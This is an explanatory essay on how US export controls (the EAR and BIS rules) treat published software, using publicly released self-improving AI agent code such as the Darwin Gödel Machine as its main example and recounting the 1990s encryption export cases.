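# US export controls and publicly available AI software and agent code

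## What do US export controls cover, and how can sharing code be an export?

United States export controls require a government license before certain goods, software and technical information, from machine tools and computer chips to computer files, go abroad or reach a foreign national. An engineer in Boston who shows a page of code to a colleague who is a foreign national may therefore have exported it. The controls stop applying to most software once its author has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, but they still cover some encryption software and files for making firearms. Some publicly available programs have an AI model rewrite the program around it, test the result and build on what works. No US rule in force requires a license to share such code. Whether a rule could require one depends first on how the existing controls work.

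### The statute, the agency and the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR are in parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They mainly cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Other agencies run separate regimes. For example, the State Department licenses items on the US Munitions List, and the Treasury administers sanctions.

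An "item" under the EAR can be a commodity, a piece of software or a body of technology. The first thing to establish about any item is whether it is "subject to the EAR", that is, within BIS's jurisdiction at all. The net is wide. BIS's *Part 734* takes in everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and some foreign-made products that contain enough controlled American content or come directly out of certain American technology. (For most destinations "enough" means more than 25 percent of the product's value. For a few heavily restricted ones the line is 10 percent, and for some sensitive items there is no minimum.)

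A pencil in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but it can go to Canada without a license, because an item subject to the EAR needs a license only if another provision requires one. According to BIS, only a relatively small percentage of the exports under its jurisdiction require a license application.

Many of those other provisions rely on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of specifically described items. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose first two characters roughly indicate what the entry covers. In 5D002, the entry for encryption software, the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, one of ten categories, and the D stands for software, one of five product groups. The matching entry for encryption technology is 5E002. Each entry also lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or crime control.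 An exporter looks up those reasons on a chart of countries, where an X in the relevant cell means that exports to that country require a license.

Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry on the list are classified as EAR99. BIS can also put an item under temporary control in the 0Y521 series while it decides on a permanent classification. Software in that series is classified as 0D521.

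### The order of an exporter's questions

BIS's *Part 732* sets out numbered steps for exporters to follow. An exporter first checks whether another agency has exclusive control of the item, then whether the item is publicly available software or technology. If it is publicly available, the exporter is nearly finished and doesn't have to consider what the software does, where it is going or who wants it. Open-source projects depend on this provision, and The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* says that openly released code generally qualifies for it. US persons remain under a separate ban on supporting weapons proliferation, even when the code involved is public.

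If an item is still subject to the regulations, the exporter classifies it, then checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The regulations contain ten "general prohibitions". Three of them depend largely on the item's place on the list and the country it is bound for. The other seven concern conduct, such as dealing with a person whom BIS has barred from exports, shipping to an embargoed country or supplying a forbidden end use, and they apply to EAR99 items as well. The exporter looks for a license exception, which is a standing permission to export without applying, on stated conditions, only after finding that a license is required. Exceptions generally do not override the seven conduct prohibitions.

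Suppose a company has written private software for running AI agents, and no entry on the Commerce Control List describes it. The software is then classified as EAR99, and the company can ordinarily send it to a customer in Germany without a license, but not to one in Iran. If BIS added an entry for such software, the sale to Germany might need a license too. If the company had published the code, a new entry alone would change nothing, because the regulations would not cover the published code.

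### Export, reexport and release

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export, in its plainest sense, as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. Emailing a file to Toronto is an export, and so is carrying a laptop there in a suitcase. A "reexport" is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, as when the recipient in Toronto forwards the file to Berlin. Sending the file back to the United States is not a reexport, as BIS confirmed in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which gave these terms most of their present wording.

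Sharing code can be an export even if the code never leaves the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer who is a citizen of India reads controlled source code while working in Seattle on a temporary visa, the release counts as an export to India. If the engineer had become a Canadian citizen before reading it, the export would be to Canada. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not cover US citizens, US permanent residents or "protected individuals". The usual applicants for deemed export licenses include universities and high-technology research institutions, according to the same document.

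A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes either on in speech or writing. BIS said in the 2016 rule that the technology or code must actually be revealed, so a brief look at a machine does not necessarily release the know-how behind it, and theoretical or potential access is not a release. Under the same rule, if a hacker uses a stolen password to take controlled technology from a database, the hacker, not the unwitting owner, has made the release.

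The deemed export rule covers "source code (but not object code)". Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, and object code is the compiled form that a machine executes. Software in either form is an item, and sending it out of the United States is an export, but the distinction matters when a foreign person sees the code without its crossing a border. The same distinction applies abroad because the definition of reexport parallels that of export, so showing controlled source code to a German citizen in Canada can be a "deemed reexport". BIS describes the rule as treating source code as technology. The likely reasoning is that a person who reads source code learns how the program works, while a person who runs object code learns mainly what it does. The line is imperfect, though. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that an engineer can,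 with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, and that BIS leaves object code out anyway.

The carve-out rarely applies to AI agents, because developers commonly write them in Python and distribute the readable text. A foreign colleague who opens the project therefore sees source code.

BIS's *§ 772.1 Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations* defines "software" as a collection of one or more programs fixed in any tangible medium. A program is a sequence of instructions in, or convertible into, a form that a computer can execute. "Technology" is information necessary for developing, producing, using, installing or repairing an item, among other activities, and it can take almost any form, from a drawing to a spoken explanation. Many entries control only "required" technology, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. BIS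 gives the example of a product that is controlled if it operates at 400 MHz or above. If a manufacturer's existing production methods get it no further than 399 MHz, only the additional methods needed to reach 400 MHz are "required".

### What the user of an AI agent receives

BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Executive Order 14434, which President Donald Trump signed on September 29, 2026, requires federal agencies to make this change. BIS adopted the new terms in a footnote to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule on overseas data centers, so the "advanced SI semiconductors" in that rule are AI chips. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Some agencies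 were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). In the EAR, "SI" now has two meanings, because it already stood for "Significant Items", one of the reasons for control.

An AI agent has separable layers, and export law treats each differently. The model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The agent code, which developers also call the scaffold, is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. Through a hosted service, a company runs a model on its own machines and lets customers send it requests over an API, a programming interface.

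Someone who downloads an agent's repository usually gets the agent code without a model, and has to connect it to one before the agent can do anything. The files are mostly source code, but they also include prompts, which are written instructions to the model. Prompts fit BIS's definition of a program less well and may be closer to technology. Downloading weights, by contrast, gives the user the model itself. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that weights combined with the model's architecture are the entire functioning model, and concludes that giving a foreign person access to them is probably a release of technology.

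A customer who calls an API sends a request and gets an answer, while the model's weights and source code stay on the company's machines. That looks more like buying a service than receiving an item, and BIS wrote in 2016 that, apart from two narrow provisions, the EAR do not control services as such. The government took a broader view in June 2026, when it demanded a license for foreign nationals' use of two hosted models.

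### A public agent that rewrites its own code

Self-improving agent code has a model rewrite the agent's own code or instructions, tests the result and builds on what works. A well-documented public example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) described in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The researchers work at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the company Sakana AI. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would alter itself only after proving the change beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates changes by experiment instead.

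The run starts with one simple coding agent that uses a commercial model and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those that score well and have few working descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own codebase, creating a new agent.

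Testing comes in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a collection of real repair jobs from open-source Python projects, a new agent first gets ten tasks to check whether it can still edit code. Agents that pass get 50 more. Those that solve over 40 percent of the 60 and rank among the archive's top two get another 140, for a total of 200.

The archive keeps every agent that compiles and can still edit a codebase, including agents that did worse than their parents, and discards the rest. This proved useful because the best SWE-bench agent's lineage included two dips in performance. A variant that kept only its latest working version did worse, and so did one in which an unchanging agent made all the edits.

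After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The gains came from ordinary changes: viewing a file by line numbers, replacing a short string instead of overwriting the whole file as the original tool did, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. The model stayed frozen, and the agents could not change the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, so "self-improving" here describes the scaffold. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a significant sum in API fees.

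The transfer experiment is the most relevant to export controls. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench run, which had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and connected it to other models without evolving it further. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23.0 and 33.0 percent. Much of the improvement is therefore in the agent's files. A person who downloads the finished agent gets that improvement without running the two-week search, though the size of the benefit depends on the model they use. The researchers open-sourced the code and said they would also release the full archive of changes.

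### What such agents have reached since

Other groups have extended the method, mostly in public papers. One extension makes more of the system editable. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its improvement procedure partly fixed, whereas later systems such as Hyperagents allow the modification procedure itself to be rewritten, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

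Scores have risen too, although the comparisons are rough because research groups use different models and task samples. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports results for two systems on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, scored 56.7 percent, and the still later Mendel Gödel Machine scored 78.3 percent. Some of that difference may come from the underlying models.

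*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement because it holds the model constant. Its system gives the agent more evidence for each edit by letting it compare its own runs on several tasks, or compare its failed attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. The evolved scaffold scored 96.9 percent with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though a strong model would have done well on many of those exercises anyway.

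The first author is at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. The code is on the public site GitHub, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. A user with suitable hardware can therefore run the whole agent from downloaded files, without a hosted service.

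## When is code published, and why does that take it outside the rules?

Two provisions take published code outside the EAR. Section 734.3(b)(3) lists the kinds of information and software that the regulations do not cover, the most important being "published" material. Section 734.7 defines "published" and makes exceptions for some encryption software and gun files.

### The list in section 734.3(b)(3)

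Under BIS's section 734.3(b)(3), information and software are not subject to the EAR if they are published, come out of fundamental research, are part of the teaching in a catalog course at an academic institution, appear in a patent or an open patent application, or belong to certain work on technical standards. The section also excludes non-proprietary system descriptions and telemetry data, which rarely matter for agent code. These exclusions do not cover physical goods, so a robot stays subject to the EAR even if its maker has put the complete design online.

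According to BIS's 2016 answers to frequently asked questions, the teaching provision allows a professor to teach a graduate course on very fast integrated circuits to foreign students without a license, even if the course includes unpublished laboratory results. The same should hold for a university course on building AI agents. A company cannot use this provision for training courses it sells, but a seminar may count as publication if it is open to everyone interested and the fee is tied to the seminar's costs.

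Some information is outside the EAR even if it is not on the list, because it is not "technology". BIS says this is true of an item's basic function or purpose, so a developer can tell a foreign customer what a private agent is for without exporting anything.

### What counts as published

*§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations) begins with a general test under which unclassified technology or software is published when someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". "Unclassified" means only that the government has not formally made the information a national security secret, so a program can be sensitive and match an entry on the Commerce Control List and still be unclassified.

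The regulation introduces its examples of publication with "such as", so other routes can qualify too. The examples include subscriptions that any individual can obtain or buy, libraries or other collections open to the public, and unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show that the interested public can generally attend. BIS treats a conference as open if all technically qualified people are eligible to attend and can take notes. The conference can still be open if the organizers charge a reasonable fee or pick attendees on scientific merit, but not if they ban note-taking altogether.

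For most code, the relevant example of publication is "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". BIS set no minimum audience or posting period. In the rulemaking that produced the present wording, one commenter called this a loophole because the site might be obscure and the posting brief. Another warned of intentional abuse, and a third pointed out that releasing technology that had been subject to the EAR would seem to free it from them. BIS kept the wording and confirmed that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. So the owner of a controlled but unclassified program can apparently remove it from the EAR by publishing it.

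The rules are less clear about leaked code. A commenter noted that the definition of "published" does not address information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner". BIS agreed, and said only that other laws deal with such cases. If a thief uploads a company's private agent code to a public website, it is uncertain whether the code counts as published for a person who downloads it.

The last example covers work that has not yet been published. An author may send a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, conference organizers, or researchers doing fundamental research, as long as the author intends the work to become public if it is accepted. The recipients can be foreign. The list does not name source code, but code easily fits under "some other representation of knowledge." A team can therefore submit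 its code with a paper to a journal in the Netherlands without a license.

The exclusion also covers the act of publishing. BIS explained in its 2016 answers that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Otherwise, the first upload of a file might need a license because it makes the file available abroad, while every later copy would not need one.

### From price to redistribution

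Until 2016, the test for whether code was published depended heavily on price. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) defined information as published when it became "generally accessible to the interested public in any form". For software, that meant general distribution, either free or for no more than the cost of reproduction and distribution.

The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was called until 2002, explained the price test with the case of a consulting firm that prints manuals on chip plants for about $500 each and sells them for about $15,000. The manuals were subject to the EAR because the price was above cost. A software seller's price could include overhead and a normal profit on copying and distribution, but not the cost of development. The agency reasoned that a publisher should receive nothing for the "inherent value" of the information. Oddly,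 if a public library held a copy of the manual, the information in it was exempt however much the firm charged.

The 2016 rewrite replaced the price ceiling with a test based on whether recipients may redistribute the material. BIS said the new definition had the same scope and a simpler structure, but examples suggest that the scope changed. A $15,000 manual that anyone can buy and redistribute freely now appears to count as published, though it did not before. Free software whose terms forbid redistribution may no longer qualify, although it appeared to under the old definition. The change probably matters little for expensive software, since its vendors usually forbid copying.

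BIS clarified that copyright does not count as a "restriction" under the new test, and neither do generic property rights in the physical medium. Without that clarification, almost no book or program would qualify as published, because copyright limits copying by default. BIS also noted that its wording was substantially the same as that of four international groups in which the United States coordinates export controls with other countries, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods.

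### Research that nobody has published yet

A laboratory may share code for months before posting it. Under BIS's section 734.8, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, technology or software that comes out of fundamental research is not subject to the EAR during that period if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly within the research community, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

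BIS's 2015 draft of this section mentioned only technology. Thirty-two commenters objected, arguing that researchers may write up findings in "natural-language or computer language". BIS agreed and added software to the final rule, but declined to add physical goods.

Whether research is fundamental depends on the freedom and intention to publish it, not on whether it is done at a corporate laboratory or a university. A sponsor may check a paper for patent problems or for its own confidential data, but if the sponsor can suppress the results, they are subject to the EAR.

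Suppose a US university team builds an agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine and plans to publish everything. It can share the unpublished archive of agents with a Chinese doctoral student without a license. If the team then decides to withhold one component because it is too good at finding software vulnerabilities, that component becomes subject to the EAR, while the rest of the project does not. BIS says this in its answers about a nearly identical case, in which an investigator withholds results because of security concerns. The change is not retroactive. The team would have to determine whether the component needs a license, which depends on its classification and destination. It could have avoided this step by publishing everything.

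The exclusion does not cover private material used in the research. If a company lends the team its unpublished agent code, that code stays subject to the EAR unless the company has agreed to let the university publish it freely.

The idea behind section 734.8 comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Ronald Reagan issued in September 1985. The directive's text, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), gives as background the Eastern Bloc's effort to acquire American technology for military use. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, had found a significant transfer of technology to the Soviet Union but concluded that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to it.

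NSDD-189 made it policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research, agencies were to use classification, and to decide on it before awarding the grant where possible. The directive is narrower than section 734.8 because its operative rules concern federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. They do not cover an agent written by a hobbyist or a self-funded one from a startup.

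NSDD-189 also makes an exception for restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and the memorandum circulated with it left the administration a loophole. Because the directive is presidential policy, a later president can replace it.

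### Why the government leaves published code alone

The Reagan administration gave open science as its reason. In a public statement (Reagan Library 1985), the White House cited a widespread concern that efforts to keep sensitive technology from adversaries could restrain the exchange of basic scientific information. The directive tied this exchange to security as well as liberty, because American science needs a free exchange of ideas and scientific leadership is part of the country's strength. That argument fits a university group publishing a new agent design better than a company giving away a finished product.

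BIS has also given futility as a reason, though for patents, not software. Anyone can take patented technology from the public record and pass it on, so, in BIS's words, "it is impossible to impose export controls that would restrict access". The same reasoning applies to code that thousands of people have already copied. It does not explain why the first posting is not controlled, because the public does not have the code until then. A government that wanted to control a new agent would have to act before its release, when it could call control futile only if people abroad could get or write something equivalent.

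Free speech is another reason for the exclusion, and it may be the most durable one, because BIS can change its mind about what helps science or which controls are futile but cannot waive the First Amendment. A rule that requires official permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust. Private litigants pressed this argument in the encryption disputes of the 1990s, but neither BIS's 2016 answers nor the older official ones give it as a reason for the exclusion.

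### Could BIS simply change the definition?

The exclusion for published software is a regulation, so BIS can amend it. BIS has amended section 734.7 three times since the 2016 rewrite, and the exceptions for encryption and gun files show that some published software can remain controlled. In 2015 BIS called the exclusion of published information one of its "long-standing positions", which describes a policy rather than a legal limit. The Linux Foundation believes subjecting published software to the EAR would be a major shift in policy.

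Congress clearly set its own limits on sanctions, but it is harder to tell whether it did so for export controls. Most US sanctions depend on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency. The U.S. Code exempts some things from this power, including personal communications that transfer nothing of value and certain donations, such as food and medicine.

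In the late 1980s, the Berman Amendment added "information or informational materials" to the list of exemptions in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Congress revised the wording in 1994 so that the exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", according to *Legislative History Berman Amendment*. The president cannot use IEEPA to ban such exports directly or indirectly, even to a country under sanctions. Because the protection is in the statute, the Treasury cannot remove it by rewriting its regulations.

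Any protection in ECRA is less direct. A subsection headed "Relationship to IEEPA" appears to stop BIS from using ECRA to control items that IEEPA's exceptions protect. If so, the Berman Amendment binds BIS too, and a developer could argue that source code on a public website is informational material.

The government could answer this argument because the Berman Amendment does not protect exports that are "otherwise controlled" for certain purposes under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the older export control statute, most of which Congress repealed when it passed ECRA. If controls under ECRA now take the place of the old ones, BIS could list published agent code despite the amendment. If they do not, the amendment might block the listing. It is therefore unsettled whether BIS can delete the exclusion or whether the statute protects it. BIS could issue a rule deleting the exclusion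 through its ordinary process, but a challenger might have a statutory argument against the rule as well as a constitutional one.

### One agent framework, four ways of sharing it

Suppose an American company writes an agent framework in Python that lets a model run commands, keep notes and revise its own instructions. The framework contains no unusual encryption, and no entry on the Commerce Control List describes it. Whether it is subject to the EAR depends on how the company shares it.

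If the company puts the framework in a public GitHub repository under an ordinary open-source license, the code is published and is not subject to the EAR. Compiled versions are also not subject to it, because the Bureau of Export Administration considered machine-readable code publicly available if the source it was compiled from is. The company does not have to find out who downloads the files. According to the Linux Foundation's *Understanding US export controls with open source projects* (2021), this remains true if the code uses standard encryption, and only projects with non-standard cryptography have to notify the government by email. The Foundation also advises projects to keep technical discussion public, because a private exchange of technical information may not count as published. A maintainer who explains an unreleased feature to a foreign user by direct message could be exporting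 technology, even though the code in the repository is not subject to the EAR.

If the framework's code is in a private repository, it is not published, so it is subject to the EAR. A foreign contributor's access is an export if they download the code in Berlin, and a deemed export if they read it in Chicago on a temporary visa. Neither ordinarily needs a license because the framework is EAR99.

A plan to open the repository later may not take the code outside the EAR now. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) excluded software that was "already published or will be published", while the current text refers only to software that is published. The contributor's access could still be outside the EAR if they are co-writing a paper that the code accompanies, or if the project is fundamental research. It is unclear whether these provisions cover a company finishing a product that it plans to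 open-source next month. The company is free to publish and intends to, but it is not obvious that product engineering is research whose results people ordinarily share within a research community.

Whether a gated download counts as published depends on how the company controls access. BIS's 2016 answers do not cover downloads that require a login, but they include some comparable cases. A library that controls entry for physical security is still open to the public, and a conference can charge for registration. If anyone who enters an email address can download the framework, it is probably published. If the company reviews each application and chooses whom to admit, the framework is probably not available "without restriction to any individual", and is therefore subject to the EAR. The closest support for selective access is that BIS allows conferences to choose attendees by technical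 competence, but applying that to software would be a stretch. If the company refused people by nationality, the distribution would be even harder to describe as unlimited.

The definition of "published" is hardest to apply when a company posts code for anyone to read but limits redistribution in the license. A literal reading excludes this code because the license restricts further dissemination. Yet BIS does not count copyright protections as restrictions, and a license that forbids sharing copies may do little more than restate copyright law. Newspaper websites also restrict copying, and their articles are clearly published. Even open-source licenses can set conditions on redistribution, such as requiring people to pass on the source code, and the Linux Foundation treats all open-source projects as published.

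The rules are probably best read as treating openly posted code as published if copyright imposes the only limits on it. Code that users can get only after agreeing to keep it confidential is not published. Other contract terms that bind users fall between these two cases. For example, a clause that forbids users to pass the framework to anyone in China is plainly a restriction on dissemination, so a company that added it out of caution might bring its code back under the EAR.

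BIS's guidance may not settle whether code is subject to the EAR. Under section 734.3(d), BIS's classifications and advisory opinions are not determinations that an item is subject to the EAR, and no one can rely on them as such.

### Paid help to a foreign military user

Suppose the framework is in the public repository, and a foreign military organization hires one of the framework's American authors to install and adapt it. The public code is still not subject to the EAR, but the author's work may need a license under the eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*. "US persons" include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and the restrictions also apply to them abroad.

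Section 744.6(b) bars US persons from giving unlicensed "support" to certain activities. These include nuclear explosive devices and missiles in specified countries, and chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS's rule *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added military intelligence to the list. The current version covers military-intelligence users in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and in the countries under the strictest US controls.

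"Support" covers moving an item that is not subject to the EAR between foreign countries, or within one, when the person knows it is for one of these uses. It also covers "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit one of them. Payment is not required, so free help could count. The author therefore needs a license to adapt the framework for a Chinese military-intelligence unit, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

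Helping a logistics unit of the Chinese army with public code would fall under section 744.6(b) only if the author knew that the work might assist military intelligence or one of the listed weapons activities. The unit's military status alone is not enough. BIS proposed extending the rule to military users more generally in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), relying on a statutory amendment about US persons' activities and foreign military, security and intelligence services. The text in force in August 2026 did not include that extension. Even when section 744.6(b) does not apply, any new, unpublished code written for the client is subject to the EAR, and the State Department separately controls services directly related to items on the US Munitions List.

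It is less certain how section 744.6 applies to a maintainer who only posts code and learns that a military-intelligence unit is using it. BIS expressly excluded published software from the section's separate controls on help for advanced chipmaking, but made no such express exclusion for military intelligence or weapons. Still, uploading a file to a public site in the United States is not a shipment between foreign countries, and it is hard to call it a service for one particular user. The safer conclusion is that posting alone is not support, but that answering the unit's technical questions or customizing the code for it probably is.

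Under section 744.6(c), BIS can also notify a US person that a license is required because an activity "could involve" prohibited support. The notice can go to that person alone, and it can be oral at first, with written confirmation within two working days. Such a notice could stop the author's consulting work for a particular client while leaving the repository open to everyone, including that client.

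## How did publishing encryption code come to need a license, and what did the courts say?

In the 1990s, the exclusion for published software did not cover encryption, so Americans generally needed a license to post an encryption program online. An engineer, a graduate student and a law professor each challenged the rules in court. One appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but none of the three cases left an appellate decision in force on whether the license requirement was constitutional. The cases therefore did not establish that the government cannot control code, although people often say they did.

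### Encryption as a munition

Encryption turns a readable message into text that only someone with the right key can decode. The government objected to its spread because the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. In their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, a brief in the engineer's case, the U.S. Departments of State and Commerce argued that foreign use of encryption can seriously weaken that effort.

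Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed encryption exports under the Arms Export Control Act and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The US Munitions List, which also covers tanks and body armor, included cryptographic software with the "capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality" (quoted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey 1996). A program could therefore be a munition because of what it could do, even if a civilian had written it for private email.

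The ITAR had their own exemption for information in the "public domain". In the engineer's case, the State Department argued that this exemption covered only "technical data" and that cryptographic software was not technical data. On that reading, an encryption program that anyone could download for free was still a munition.

### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their messages and files. In June 1991, someone posted it to Usenet, a worldwide network of online discussion groups. Federal prosecutors in San Jose, California, spent about three years investigating whether anyone had illegally exported the program, which they treated as a munition. The maximum penalty was 51 months in prison, according to Charles Arthur of The Independent.

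Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer said that Zimmermann "gave it to friends" to promote his belief in the right to privacy and never intentionally exported it, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

In January 1996, the prosecutor, William Keane, closed the investigation without giving a reason. "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," Keane told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in a mailing-list post by McCullagh (1996). The investigation ended without a court deciding whether putting a file on a server that foreigners can reach is an export, or whether an author is responsible for a copy that someone else uploads.

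### Karn's book and Karn's disk

In February 1994, network engineer Phil Karn tested the rules by asking the State Department whether a textbook, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, needed an export license. The book explains encryption methods and prints the source code for several of them. The department answered within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction, but said this did not apply to two disks available from the author.

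Karn then submitted a disk containing the source code printed in the book. The department classified it as a "defense article". Karn appealed twice within the department and lost both times. The U.S. Department of State (1995) rejected the second appeal in a June 1995 letter, reaffirming that the disk was on the Munitions List. Karn's web page, *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), covers the dispute.

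Karn sued in September 1995, and Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government the following March. Richey held that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing the department's classification of the disk, though the statute could not block Karn's constitutional claims.

On free speech, Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the source code and its explanatory comments, then asked whether the control was justified anyway. That depended on the government's reason for it. Courts presume a restriction on speech invalid if the government imposes it because of the ideas expressed. If the reason is unrelated to those ideas, courts apply a more lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about burning a draft card. Under that test, the restriction must be within the government's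 constitutional power, advance an important interest and limit speech no more than that interest requires.

Richey found that the government wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their communications, not to suppress anything Karn had to say, and that the control passed the *O'Brien* test. Karn had objected that the same algorithms were already widely available abroad. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and declined to weigh the actual harm to national security. As a result, the government did not have to prove that controlling the disk would achieve anything, which made the test easy to pass.

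Karn also argued that it was irrational to control the export of the disk but not the book. Richey disagreed, because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort than using the disk.

The ruling has limited weight as precedent because a district court's decision does not bind other judges. Richey also expressly declined to rule on whether source code without comments is protected speech. When Karn appealed, the D.C. Circuit returned the case to the district court in January 1997 without deciding the constitutional questions. By then the control had a new legal basis, which did not expressly bar judicial review.

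### Executive Order 13026

President Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 on November 15, 1996, moving most encryption from the State Department's jurisdiction to the Commerce Department's. In an accompanying memorandum, the White House (1996) acknowledged that people increasingly used encryption to protect privacy in nonmilitary settings and that the encryption market was important to the US economy, but said that its use by international criminal organizations could threaten Americans' safety.

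On December 30, the U.S. Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all cryptographic items from the Munitions List except those specifically made or adapted for military use. The same day, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration brought the rest under the EAR with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), which classified encryption software under ECCN 5D002.

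Publicly available software was outside the EAR, so the move alone would have freed a good deal of code, but Clinton directed that this exclusion not apply to encryption software. His order controlled the software because of its "functional capacity" to encrypt data, "rather than because of any possible informational value". Because an encryption program does the same job as a scrambling telephone, the government would license both. The order also covered source code, on the ground that a user can "easily and mechanically" turn it into object code.

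The Commerce Department could normally relax a national security control when comparable products were available abroad, but Clinton's order ruled this out for encryption. Karn's argument that foreigners already had the code would therefore fail under the new rules too.

The functional rationale was also useful in court. Eight months earlier, Richey had upheld the control on Karn's disk because the government's reason was unrelated to the ideas in the code. The order made that reason presidential policy.

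### Posting as export, printing as free speech

The 1996 rules defined "export" specially for encryption software, in a passage that *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999) quotes. The definition covered making the software available over the internet to people outside the United States, unless the person who posted it took "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". Posting an encryption program on an open website was therefore an export even if no one abroad had downloaded it. Encryption software needed a license to be published online, although online publication took other software outside the EAR.

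License applicants could not predict the result, because officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but referred applications had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the Commerce Department, which was supposed to decide "within a reasonable time". After that, the rules did not allow the applicant to go to court.

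Printed source code was exempt. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the government had exempted it case by case before 1996 and then made the practice official. The Commerce Department reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan, but a book of ordinary listings could be exported anywhere without a license. The same program did need a license if it was on a disk or a public web page.

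Karn asked the Commerce Department to classify the disk under the new rules, and in 1997 the department put it under 5D002. William Reinsch, the undersecretary who rejected Karn's appeal, said the disk's instructions could make a computer encrypt data with little further effort. A person starting from the book had to type or scan the code, then find every error, because a program may fail if a single character is wrong.

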